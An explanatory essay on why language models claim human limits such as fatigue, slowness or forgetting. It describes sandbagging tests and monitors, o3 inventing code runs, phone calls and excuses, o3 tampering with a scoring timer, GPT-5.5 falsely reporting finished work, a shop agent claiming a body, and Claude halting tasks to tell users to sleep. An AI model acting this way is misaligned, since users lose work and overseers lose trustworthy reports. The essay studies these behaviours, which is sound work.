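# When language models misattribute human limitations and needs to themselves

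## What it means for a language model to claim a human limit

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. The models learned to write from text that people wrote, and they sometimes describe themselves as a person would. For example, Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce told a user to go to bed first and added, "I'll play with my cellphone for a while." XiaoIce had no cellphone and no leisure time. The line comes from one of 395 exchanges that DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gathered from news stories, social media and research papers for *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, which catalogues the ways a program's text can sound human.

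Most lines of this kind do little harm. A narrower group claims a human limit or need, as when a model writes that it is tired, that a job will take weeks, or that it has forgotten something. These claims matter more now that models work for long stretches. A model that writes as if it had no time left may stop early, and a user who believes a job will take weeks may plan around a delay that never comes. Judging such claims requires knowing a little about how assistants are made.

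### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers give the model the opening of a document (a book, a piece of code, a forum thread) and adjust the model to better predict what comes next. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about a word or part of one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that prediction demands a lot. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a forum argument, it needs some representation of the people arguing, including what they want and how they write.

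This stage produces a base model, which continues documents. Developers can get a crude assistant from it by laying out a document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's part. In post-training, they improve on this by running many such dialogues and adjusting the model towards the replies they prefer. The character whose replies the model learns to produce is the Assistant persona. When a chat model writes "I", the word most naturally refers to this character, which causes problems because a character can have traits that the software lacks.

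The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, up to a maximum number of tokens. It includes the conversation so far, with the model's own output, and any documents the user has supplied. Only this text and the parameters learned in training affect the next reply.

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software around it, called the harness, provides those tools, manages the context window and controls when the agent continues. The harness affects what the agent can do. When testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reworked the instructions and tools around one leading model, its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. With the best of these harnesses, a model also needed only about 13% of the tokens to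 reach the same 25% success rate. So "I can't do that" may be true under one harness and false under another, and anyone checking the claim has to consider both the model and the harness.

### Two conditions

A language model misattributes a human limit to itself when it claims a limit or need that it doesn't have but that a person in its place would have. If the claim didn't have to be false, the definition would include every honest admission of a limit, and without the comparison to a person, it would include any mistake a model makes about itself.

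A person who has answered questions for nine hours gets worse at it and recovers with rest. A language model may say "I am tired," but its parameters do not change during a conversation, and a night's pause does nothing for it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists a body, persistent learning during use and a stable internal state of the human kind among the things current models lack, so there is little in which fatigue could build up. A model's performance can still decline in a long conversation as the context window fills, because models often use material in a very long context less reliably than in a short one. Shortening the context fixes this immediately.

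*AI and World Models* (2026) treats a model's "I feel" statements as strictly false, a product of the training data, while Marks and colleagues call conscious experience in AI systems plausible but highly uncertain. The definition does not depend on resolving this, because a model that says it is tired also implies that its performance has dropped and would recover with rest, which is false whether or not the model feels anything.

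Suppose a coding agent writes "This will take two weeks" about work it is going to do itself, then finishes the same afternoon. This meets the definition because the estimate was false of the agent but may have been fair for a human programmer. It can be hard to tell whom such a sentence is about. If the agent was estimating how long the user's own team would need, it made no claim about itself. Two weeks may also be correct for the agent if the job includes a two-week experiment or a wait for somebody's approval.

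When a language model outputs "I cannot remember that", the statement is often true. One output that DeVrio and colleagues collected from Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant of 2023, reads "Why am I incapable of remembering anything between sessions?" This describes a real limit, because the model has no access to earlier conversations unless a harness stores them and puts them back into the context window. Most people don't have this limit, since they remember yesterday's conversation, so the output doesn't misattribute a human limit to the model. A model does misattribute one when it declines to repeat the user's opening request because "that was a while ago", even though the request is still in the window. A person might say the same thing, but it is false of the model. An intermediate case is a model that has overlooked a passage in a long document. "I may have missed it" would be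 accurate there, but "I can't remember" overstates the problem, because the text is still available to read again.

*"I am running out of space"* is the hardest of the four cases. Models do run out of context window, so the sentence is false only if the amount is wrong. An agent that hurries to finish with most of its window free has misjudged a machine's limit; developers who saw this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it "context anxiety". People have no context window, but a person who had written that much in one sitting would be short of time or patience and would start wrapping up. This comparison is looser than the one with tiredness, and the case is borderline under the definition.

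### Where a false self-description could come from

The most obvious source of these claims is text in which people write about themselves. Nearly everyone who describes a day's work in a pre-training corpus gets tired, so a model that learns to continue such descriptions also learns to mention tiredness where a person would. Marks and colleagues give this explanation for why Claude has written of "our ancestors" and why OpenAI's model o3 has claimed to run code on its own laptop.

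*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that the Assistant can pick up traits from human characters in its training data. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 very short stories in which one human character helps another with a task. The helper always gives good advice and never states a preference, but the narration hints at one. For example, the helper's fingers pause over the keys when spreadsheets come up. The researchers then had the Assistant choose between spreadsheet work and emotional support. After neutral stories, it chose spreadsheets 43% of the time. This fell to 16% after stories hinting that the helper disliked spreadsheets and liked comforting people, and rose to 66% after stories with the opposite hints. None of these stories contained an AI. In preliminary runs, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans.

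That is good evidence that a human's reluctance at the keyboard can transfer to the Assistant. It is weaker evidence about tiredness or slowness, because the trait was a preference and the stories were far more concentrated than they would be in an ordinary corpus. In a related experiment on a base model, the transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed their stories with ordinary pre-training text. Earlier, Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated which documents in real pre-training data had most influenced a reply in which an assistant objected to being shut down. One of the most influential was about a human struggling to survive in a desert.

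Pre-training corpora also contain a lot of text about AI systems, including chatbot transcripts, product reviews, complaints and science fiction. Marks and colleagues report that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current ones, and that internal features associated with Amazon's Alexa or with video-game characters are commonly active while a model writes as the Assistant. A model trained today has been trained on many accounts of assistants from 2023 that could not open an image or search the web. If it repeats their disclaimers when it has those tools, its claim is false. This error copies a limit from earlier AI systems rather than from humans, who can look at pictures, but it can harm the user just as much.

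There is some reason to expect models to describe AI assistants in general when asked about themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 models showed behaviours such as giving in to pushback or breaking a policy, across nine evaluations, and asked the models to predict their own rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models scored 0.04 when given a description of the situation and 0.24 when shown the exact test questions. Their predictions scored 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. Most of these evaluations concern tendencies rather than limits, so applying the result to limits is an inference, but it seems unlikely that a model that cannot distinguish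 its own behaviour from that of other models would have a precise picture of its own stamina.

Post-training is the remaining possible cause of these claims. Developers generally do not want an assistant to pose as a person. DeVrio and colleagues cite an early set of rules for dialogue systems, by Glaese and colleagues, that forbids a system from claiming to have a body, relationships, opinions or emotions, or to be human. Rules like these should reduce talk of tiredness. But a grader who likes modest disclaimers may reward false ones along with true ones, and an apology that gives a reason may score better than a botched attempt. Marks and colleagues discuss a clear example, in which a developer wants the model to keep its system prompt, the standing instructions it has received, confidential. The model can do this by saying either "I don't know" or "I can't say", but "I don't know" is a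 false claim of ignorance, and a developer who rewards it is directly training the model to claim a limit it doesn't have.

Post-training can also push a model towards sounding human. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the longer post, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and converse naturally. But Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward expressions of frustration or distress, which is some evidence that these come from pre-training.

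A researcher could partly separate these origins by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. If a false limit shows up only after post-training, the rewards probably produced it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for behaviour in general. It reports that post-training made models resemble people less across model families, and that the gap has widened in newer models. This fits the idea that models pick up human traits in pre-training and that later training weakens them. It does not settle the question for self-descriptions, because a model can match human subjects badly in a reasoning experiment and still write that it needs a break. It is also getting harder to tell whether a false limit came from human text or AI text, because recent corpora contain the output of earlier chatbots, including whatever those chatbots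 picked up from people.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues combine much of this into a single account, which they do not claim is original. They propose that a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and imagined AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. It can also teach new skills, but the Assistant remains a character that the model simulates.

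One way to state the mechanism treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Let *h* be a hypothesis about the character, *x* a user's message and *y* the reply that developers reward. Training then shifts the weight on *h* roughly as Bayes' rule would:

P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*h*) · P(*y* | *x*, *h*)

Here P(*h*) is the weight the hypothesis had beforehand, and P(*y* | *x*, *h*) is how likely such a character would be to give that reply. Marks and colleagues think it somewhat too strong to say that post-training is only this reweighting. As an approximation, though, the idea explains some strange results. Models that learn to insert security holes into code without being asked go on to express hostility in unrelated conversations, because sabotage is evidence of a malicious character. The effect disappears if the user's message in training requests insecure code, since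 doing what the user asked is not evidence of malice.

The same account applies to how a model describes itself. If post-training includes thousands of replies in which the Assistant is courteous, expert and open about being an AI, but hardly any in which it estimates its own working time, those replies favour a character like a knowledgeable professional. They carry almost no information about whether this professional needs an afternoon or two weeks for a task, so the estimate depends on P(*h*), and the professionals in pre-training text are nearly all human. The account therefore predicts that the model will claim human limits wherever post-training provides no evidence about them. Research on models' internal representations is consistent with the premise. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Christina Lu and others which found that models represent the Assistant as close to helpful human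 professionals, along a dimension that already exists in base models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content can be detected from a base model's internal activity as accurately as from a post-trained model's.

On this account, training a model to deny all feeling may lead it to represent the Assistant as a character who has feelings and hides them. Marks and colleagues would rather give the model better characters to draw on, with traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with having no persistent memory. One way to do this is to train the model on documents about itself.

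The account fits both an assistant that writes "I'm exhausted", because human characters get exhausted, and one that writes "I never tire", because fictional robots never do. Without an independent way to tell which kind of character the model is drawing on, the account explains either answer after the fact. The prediction about silence in post-training is more useful, since somebody could test it by adding accurate examples on one topic, adding none on another, and seeing where the human answers persist.

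In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%, so resemblance evidently matters. But the result is hard to explain as the model inferring what kind of person the Assistant is. Third-person stories about other people aren't direct evidence about the Assistant, and responding to a prohibition by talking about bees isn't typical of any recognisable type of person. *Story Imprinting* instead describes the result as pattern matching on internal states, in which the model repeats a behaviour from a story when its state in a chat resembles its state in the story. The two explanations mostly agree about claims of human limits, because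 the overworked expert in a story resembles the Assistant under either one.

Marks and colleagues leave two large questions open: how complete their account is, and whether it will last as developers put more effort into post-training. On the first, the possibilities range from an underlying model that has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant to a neutral simulator in which everything goal-directed belongs to the character. On the second, it seems to them that the account predicted behaviour no worse at the end of 2025, after a year in which post-training grew substantially. If the account does become less accurate, human-sounding excuses will be harder to interpret. An agent that says it is running out of space might instead be stopping because stopping early once earned reward.

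### Underperformance with and without intent

A false limit matters most when the model acts on it. The result can look like sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a task or test. The word's meaning has shifted. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced on a blog, it refers to models endorsing common misconceptions more readily when the user seems less educated. The word now implies strategy, and the standard demonstrations rely on instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of this research, describes two. In one, the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. In the other, the model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its scores fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

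AISI looked for unprompted cases by running an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests, and found no model reasoning openly about intending to do badly.

Accidental sandbagging occurs when a model performs below its ability because of a false belief or a role, without aiming to hide that ability. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its context window is nearly full may hand in a sketch when it could have finished the work. Marks and colleagues, in making a point about deception, give an example that helps distinguish hiding knowledge from playing a character who lacks it. A model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate Alice lying, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets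 the same unhelpful answer either way, but Bob really doesn't know, so he isn't hiding anything. Likewise, a model that slips into the role of a slower or less able speaker performs worse without hiding its ability.

Tests for deliberate underperformance can fail to detect it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows one such test from clinical psychology. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 questions in 100 right by guessing. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand attempts, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But some models that underperform on purpose might still score about 25. When the small models in that study were told to do badly, they drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. AISI found that monitors reading a model's output sometimes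 confuse deliberate underperformance with honest mistakes, and that detection is harder when developers have trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when a prompt tells it to underperform.

A more direct way to check a suspected false limit is to correct the belief and run the task again. If an agent that stopped early finishes the job once the harness displays how much room is left, it had the ability all along and stopped because of the false belief. If nothing changes, the limit may have been real, or the agent's statement about it may never have affected the work.

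## Claims to a human body, a laptop and a weekend's work

The mildest sign that a model is writing as a human is a pronoun such as "our". When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". This is unlikely to mislead anyone, but it happens often enough that counting it gives some idea of how readily a model writes as a person.

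### How often models say "we"

*Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?*, an essay from early 2026, reports such a count. To avoid questions that looked like a test, it used ten topics that anyone might raise with a chatbot, including dreaming, jealousy, nostalgia and the fear of death. Each topic had four wordings. One used "we" ("Why do we dream?"), two used "people" or "humans", and one left the subject out ("What is the purpose of dreaming?"). Eleven models answered every wording five times without a system prompt, giving 200 responses per model and 2,200 in all.

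A filter picked out every response containing "we", "us", "our", "ours" or "ourselves". The author read all of these responses, more than 1,500, and judged whether each one placed the model among humans. A sentence like "We don't know why" did not count, because it only means that the question is open. Most ambiguous cases did not count either.

| Model | Responses that place the model among humans (of 200) | Share |
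|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 189 | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 153 | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 108 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | about 52 | 26% |

The wording of the question made a large difference to how often the models included themselves. Across all the models, the rate was 85.1% when the question used "we", 73.8% with "humans", 60.0% with "people" and 50.2% when it named nobody. Topic made an even larger difference, with a rate of 89.5% for questions about meaning and 19.1% for questions about war. Three of the Claude models never included themselves when discussing war.

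According to the essay, models do this because they follow the habits of the text they learned from. Writers who use "humans" are often discussing human nature and include themselves, while those who use "people" tend to continue with "they". Writers on war mostly report what some country or ruler did. This explanation seems right, but it limits what we can conclude from the count, because a human writer's pronouns would presumably shift with the wording too, and the essay gives no human rate to compare with Gemini's 94.5%. "We" is also an English idiom for humankind. A model that answers "Why do we dream?" with "We dream because" may only be keeping the user's grammar, and "our brains" is standard phrasing in popular science. These phrases are literally false when a model uses them, but they are very different from a claim to have slept badly, and they don't lead the model to do less.

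The author made all the judgements alone. This is a weakness, but it doesn't explain the biggest change between generations, the drop from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. The author discarded 32 of Sonnet 4.6's 111 flagged responses (28.8%) as false alarms, the highest share for any model. Even if all 111 had counted, Sonnet 4.6 would still have scored far below Sonnet 4.5's 153. Smaller gaps, like the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, are less certain. They could come from the author's leanings or from chance, especially as each model's 200 responses answer only 40 different questions.

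People outside the companies can only guess why the models differ so much. The essay suggests that GPT-4o scores low because OpenAI worked hard on its personality after complaints about flattery and about users growing attached to it. That would fit GPT-4o having the lowest score, which general ability can't explain because it is older and less capable than most of the others. The essay also proposes running the count inside the companies, on models that haven't yet had any training that targets this habit. Once a developer has trained a model not to say "our ancestors", a low score is weak evidence that the model would have dropped the phrase by itself.

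The essay also notes that these models say they are AI systems if a user asks directly, but can still write "our ancestors" two messages later. They have the information but don't use it, and the same is true in worse cases.

### A laptop "outside of ChatGPT"

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave many false accounts of what it had just done. These are harder to excuse than a model's choice of pronoun, which can be idiomatic.

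The most careful record is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce. They produced more than a thousand conversations with an early version of o3, then searched the transcripts with an AI-assisted tool. A person wrote the user's messages in some conversations, and a second AI model assigned to probe for odd behaviour wrote them in others. o3 had no tool for running code, so any statement that it had run a program was false. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and copied the result into its reply. It sometimes specified a MacBook Pro, as Marks and colleagues mention.

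In one exchange, a user asked o3 for a large random prime number. o3 supplied one and, when the user questioned it, insisted that it had tested the number with standard mathematical software. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 said it must have typed it incorrectly. It then claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch, and that it couldn't recover the original because it had already closed the program. In another case, it said it had miscopied a number by hand because the number had wrapped onto a second line of the screen.

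The laptop is an invented ability, and the excuses add invented human limits. o3 has no fingers to mistype a digit with, and it had no window open to close too early. These false limits hid a real one, which was that o3 couldn't run code. It sent the user several messages about a prime that never existed, when it could have accurately said, "I can't run code here, so I haven't checked this number." The user would then have known what to do next.

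Ordinary users saw similar behaviour within days of the release. *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects some of their reports. o3 told one user, who was looking for a place to eat oatmeal, that it had made several phone calls to a café to confirm the details, all within eight seconds. Another user asked how often alternate candidates for a Fulbright grant receive a stipend. o3 estimated about a third and cited private chats and in-person conversations among its sources.

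The LessWrong discussion of that post adds the clearest case of a misattributed human limit. A commenter reported that o3 would write that it had spent "a weekend" or "an afternoon" reading the documents it had received. In one case the reading had taken 36 seconds. A person might need a weekend to read a stack of papers, but o3 does not. The claim did not slow o3 down, because it had already finished reading, but a user who believed it would greatly overestimate how long the next batch would take.

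None of this shows how often such claims occur in everyday use. People post the failures that annoy or amuse them, and Transluce deliberately pushed o3 towards questions it could not answer honestly without admitting a limit. There is some evidence that o3 made claims more readily in general. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, on a test of publicly available facts about people, o3 answered 59% of questions correctly, compared with 47% for the earlier o1, but it also made things up in 33% of cases, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that the cause needs more research. This tendency may partly explain o3's stories about laptops and weekends.

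### The shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a self-service store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. The store was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, researched products, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window.

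On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no one by that name worked. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. During the night it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to the company's security team.

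Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day and used the date to explain why it had believed it was a real person. Its notes described a meeting with security, which also never took place, where it was told that somebody had modified it to believe this as a joke. It gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but the instructions may have contributed. They described Claudius as "the owner of a vending machine", with a name, an email address and a home office, and in ordinary text anyone who fits that description is human. The same instructions also described it as "a digital agent" and specified that people at Andon Labs would do the physical work. This correct description was available to Claudius throughout but did not prevent the episode.

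One plausible reading is that Claudius's earlier mistakes made the later ones more likely. Once it had written that it attended a contract signing, the record it was continuing described someone with a body, and claims about wearing a blazer and delivering snacks were consistent with that. The recovery also fits this reading, because the April Fool's story explained why software would have written such things and let Claudius go back to being software without contradicting its own record. This is conjecture, and a single episode can't confirm it.

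Claudius claimed human abilities here rather than human limits, and did harm by promising deliveries it could not make. The case belongs with the others because it shows how far an agent can slip into a human character during a long run, when it is reading back its own output.

The shop later moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools and revised instructions. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) mentions the identity crisis and describes no repeat of it, though it does describe other odd behavior, such as two agents spending a night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". This is mildly encouraging, but the model, tools and instructions all changed together, so it is impossible to say which of them helped, or whether the first episode was just bad luck.

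### Improvised, or rewarded?

Participants in the LessWrong discussion offered two competing explanations for why a capable model would say that it read for a weekend, and these lead to different remedies.

To the commenter who reported the weekend claims, they looked like improvisation rather than lying, as if o3 were playing a human character on very little information and filling in the gaps. The commenter argued that the claims were too obviously false to fool anybody, and that o3 gained nothing from them, since any user would rather hear that the job took 36 seconds. A person given the same task might also have said the same things in good faith. The commenter suspected that OpenAI had given o3 less of the usual assistant training, or had scrambled it with later training on problem-solving, and pointed to other signs of an unfinished character, such as odd punctuation and far too many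 tables.

A second commenter explained the human details much as the persona selection model does, and added that telling a model it is a language model gives it little guidance on how to behave, because hardly any text from before chat assistants existed showed how a language model behaves. On this view, the claim about the weekend needs no special explanation, because nothing in training ruled it out.

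Another participant was surprised that anybody still considered confusion the main explanation. o3 had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This participant argued that if another AI model had graded many of these tasks against a checklist, and o3 had learned to exploit the grader, the result would look exactly like o3, including its claims about weekend work. A reply that mentions a check may score better than one that presents the answer as a guess, because a grader that sees only the finished reply cannot verify whether o3 ran the check.

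There is independent evidence that o3 gamed its scores elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that earlier versions of o3 tried reward hacking, meaning getting the score without doing the task, in roughly 1% of all attempts. On one task, which was to speed up a piece of graphics-processor code, OpenAI reports that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time.

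The two accounts predict different things. If o3 was improvising, its false details should match what a person in its position would say, whether or not they earn a reward. Such details should also appear in other models and in settings that offer no reward for them, and they should become rarer on any topic where training supplied accurate examples. If training rewarded fabrication, false claims should cluster where they make work look checked or finished, and they should be more common in models with more of this kind of training. They would also have no particular reason to describe human activities, since an invented log from an invented server should impress a grader at least as much as a claim to have used a MacBook.

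The claim about wearing a blazer suggests that the model was improvising rather than repeating something training had rewarded. Promising a delivery might please a customer, but it is hard to think of a training task that rewarded describing one's tie or sending panicked emails to security. The pronoun count also suggests improvisation, since a grader would have no more reason to reward "our ancestors" than "human ancestors".

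Transluce's own comparison favours the explanation that reward in training causes these claims. OpenAI's reasoning models, which had much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did. But the reasoning models also write out long working before they reply and lose access to it in later turns. A model asked how it reached its last answer may therefore have no record to consult and have to invent a plausible account. OpenAI had also trained o3 to use Python while reasoning, so "I ran this" would often have been true in training. Neither the lost working nor the Python training explains why a model would claim to have used a laptop.

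The claim about the weekend is weaker evidence than the first commenter thought. o3 gains nothing by telling a user it spent a weekend reading, but the reward account depends on whether a grader once gave credit for such a claim, and a grader might well have taken a weekend with the documents as a sign of thoroughness. Only OpenAI could check this. The first commenter also conceded that the claims about the laptop and the phone calls were different, because o3 might benefit if the user believed them.

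Both accounts are probably partly right about the laptop. Reward explains why o3 insisted it had run the code, and improvisation explains why it mentioned a MacBook and blamed the missing number on a slip of the hand. If so, the human limit in these cases comes from human text, while training created the pressure to have an excuse. Other fabrications from the same weeks fit the reward account but involve no human traits. For example, one user gave o3 a hard puzzle and saw it reason that it should make up an answer to satisfy the user.

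Users can also prompt a model to play a human character. After o3 stopped producing useful analysis of a coding problem, a reader of Mowshowitz's post told it that it was clearly bored, and o3 agreed that its focus had drifted. The reader later suspected that the word "bored" had pushed o3 into a different kind of story. o3 seems to have improvised on the user's cue, which is a reason to distrust a model's confession of any human weakness that the user suggested first.

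### Whether the model "knew"

Participants also disagreed about whether o3 knew its claim about the weekend was false. One thought it clear that models in these cases know their answer is not what the user wanted and give it anyway. The commenter who had explained the human details disagreed. A model might well admit this if asked, but it can also write a small child's thoughts in language that is too sophisticated and then agree, when asked, that no child of that age would think that way, because it had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it while writing. On this view, saying that o3 knew its claim was false means that its representation of the truth was active when it wrote the claim, and only examining its internal activity could show that.

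The reply was that none of this helps the user. In some cases the reasoning summaries show a plan to deceive, followed by the deception, and the other cases look the same from outside. That is a fair description of the risk, but it is less useful to a developer, because the fix depends on the cause. If o3 failed to apply what it knew, more examples of accurate self-description should help. If it was following a strategy that had been rewarded, those examples would leave the strategy in place, and the developer would have to change what gets rewarded. Mowshowitz stresses that punishing only the false claims graders catch may teach the model to make false claims that are harder to catch.

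### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI's models were still doing this a year later. In the pronoun count, GPT-5.2 placed itself among humans about twice as often as GPT-4o. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). OpenAI removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the replies for several kinds of deception. Some kinds were more common than in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and others were less common.

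Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* (2026) discusses the chart, which shows that pretending to be human and giving overconfident answers became more common, while inventing tool results and passing off partial answers as complete became much less common. If claiming to own a laptop and inventing a program's output had the same cause, both should have become less common. The opposite trends give some support for treating them as separate problems, one about the character the model plays and the other about what its training rewarded.

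The support is modest. OpenAI warns that the method is probably biased, because GPT-5.4 Thinking itself scored differently on rewritten replies than on its original ones. Mowshowitz thinks the gains and losses roughly cancel out when measured against the rewritten replies. The category also includes more than claims of human limits such as tiredness or a lost weekend, because a reply can pretend to be human without mentioning any limit.

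False claims of finished work also persisted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and in 29% of cases the model falsely reported completing it, a higher rate than for earlier OpenAI models. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 also showed more awareness that it might be under evaluation (22%, against 12 to 17% for its predecessors), which makes it harder to know how it behaves outside tests.

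## Claude's talk of rest and sleep

In the spring of 2026, people who worked with Anthropic's Claude for hours at a time complained that it kept telling them to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found that hundreds of Reddit users had reported this, some of them months earlier, in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*. Some messages were a plain "get some rest", while others were more insistent, such as "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" One user wrote that Claude often did this around 8:30 in the morning and suggested resuming the work "in the morning".

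Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that the habit was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* reports that Claude had told McAllister to sleep in the daytime too, and that McAllister found it "too coddling at times".

### Advice to the user and claims about the model

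Advice to rest is about the user, who does need sleep, so it does not attribute a human limit to Claude, even when Claude gets the hour wrong. Claude would be attributing such a limit to itself if it said "I need to rest." Reports of the episode often conflate these two kinds of statement, although the evidence for them is very different.

When Claude suggests that "we" stop for the night, it blurs the distinction between itself and a human colleague, who would be going home too. Glitchwire quotes a developer who said that Claude finished five of eight tasks and then asked, at 4:15 in the afternoon, "Should we call it a night and pick this up tomorrow?" In a forum thread, *Claude suddenly telling me to go to bed*, another user described Claude stopping partway through a data file to say that everything else could wait. Claude never told the developer it was tired, but it stopped for a person's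 need for sleep when it could have done the other three tasks while the developer slept. These are short anecdotes without transcripts, but they are the clearest sign that the habit left work unfinished.

Direct claims of fatigue are much harder to find. *Claude Told a User It Needed Rest Mid-Deployment. Here's What's Actually Happening* describes an unnamed user who was setting up automated processes for clients when Claude said it needed to rest. The account is second-hand and includes no transcript. It attributes the remark to an overfull context window and suggests that "I need to rest" is how Claude signals declining output, but also says everything was working fine at the time. The forum thread about the data file also began with a deployment, during which Claude told the user to go to bed, so the article may be a garbled account of Claude telling a user to rest, which is more common.

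Anthropic's researchers also describe such claims as unusual. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports that assistants routinely express enthusiasm, concern and frustration, but express other human-like states, which would include hunger and fatigue, less often and mostly in roleplay.

### Why Claude told people to sleep

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may just be repeating a phrase that its training data contains for similar situations. People who work together late do tell each other to get some sleep. If this were the whole cause, Claude should give the advice in response to the cues that prompt people to give it, like a mention of a long day, and other companies' models, which learned from similar text, should give it about as often. The second prediction seems to fail.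 *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained*, a post on a site for programmers, calls Claude the only major model that interrupts work this way, and names Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. One user whom Glitchwire quotes said it was "never a thing before 4.6". Something specific to these models must therefore have made the advice so frequent, even if its wording comes from human text.

The most obvious possible explanation for Claude telling users to rest is that it was trained to care about them. Anthropic says that it rewards Claude during training for appropriate responses in sensitive conversations, and defines "appropriate" partly by human feedback and partly by its own idea of Claude's character. This explanation predicts a habit that is peculiar to Claude, changes from one version to the next, and consists of advice to the user with few complaints about Claude's own state, all of which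 matches the reports. It is also compatible with badly timed advice, because a model can't tell the time unless the harness supplies it, and a grader who reads only the transcript could easily reward a kind remark without knowing whether it was morning.

Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research company, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that a hidden instruction produces the advice. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its apps, but this can't rule out a hidden instruction because, as Willison points out, crucial portions remain unpublished. The API, through which programmers send text to the model directly, provides better evidence. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API. Yet the programmers' post recommends a line that forbids comments on the user's sleep, and says it works over the API as well as in the apps. If API users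 needed the line, the apps' prompt can't be the only cause.

Derikiants also suggested that Claude uses "good night" to close a conversation when its context window is nearly full. If so, the advice should depend on how much of the window is used, regardless of the hour or whether the user has said they are tired. Some evidence supports this. A news agency report, Newswav's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait*, describes the advice as coming after long chats, and the user with the data file had kept one conversation open for three days. But a full window can't explain why Claude told another user, who was just getting started, that they had "done enough for today."

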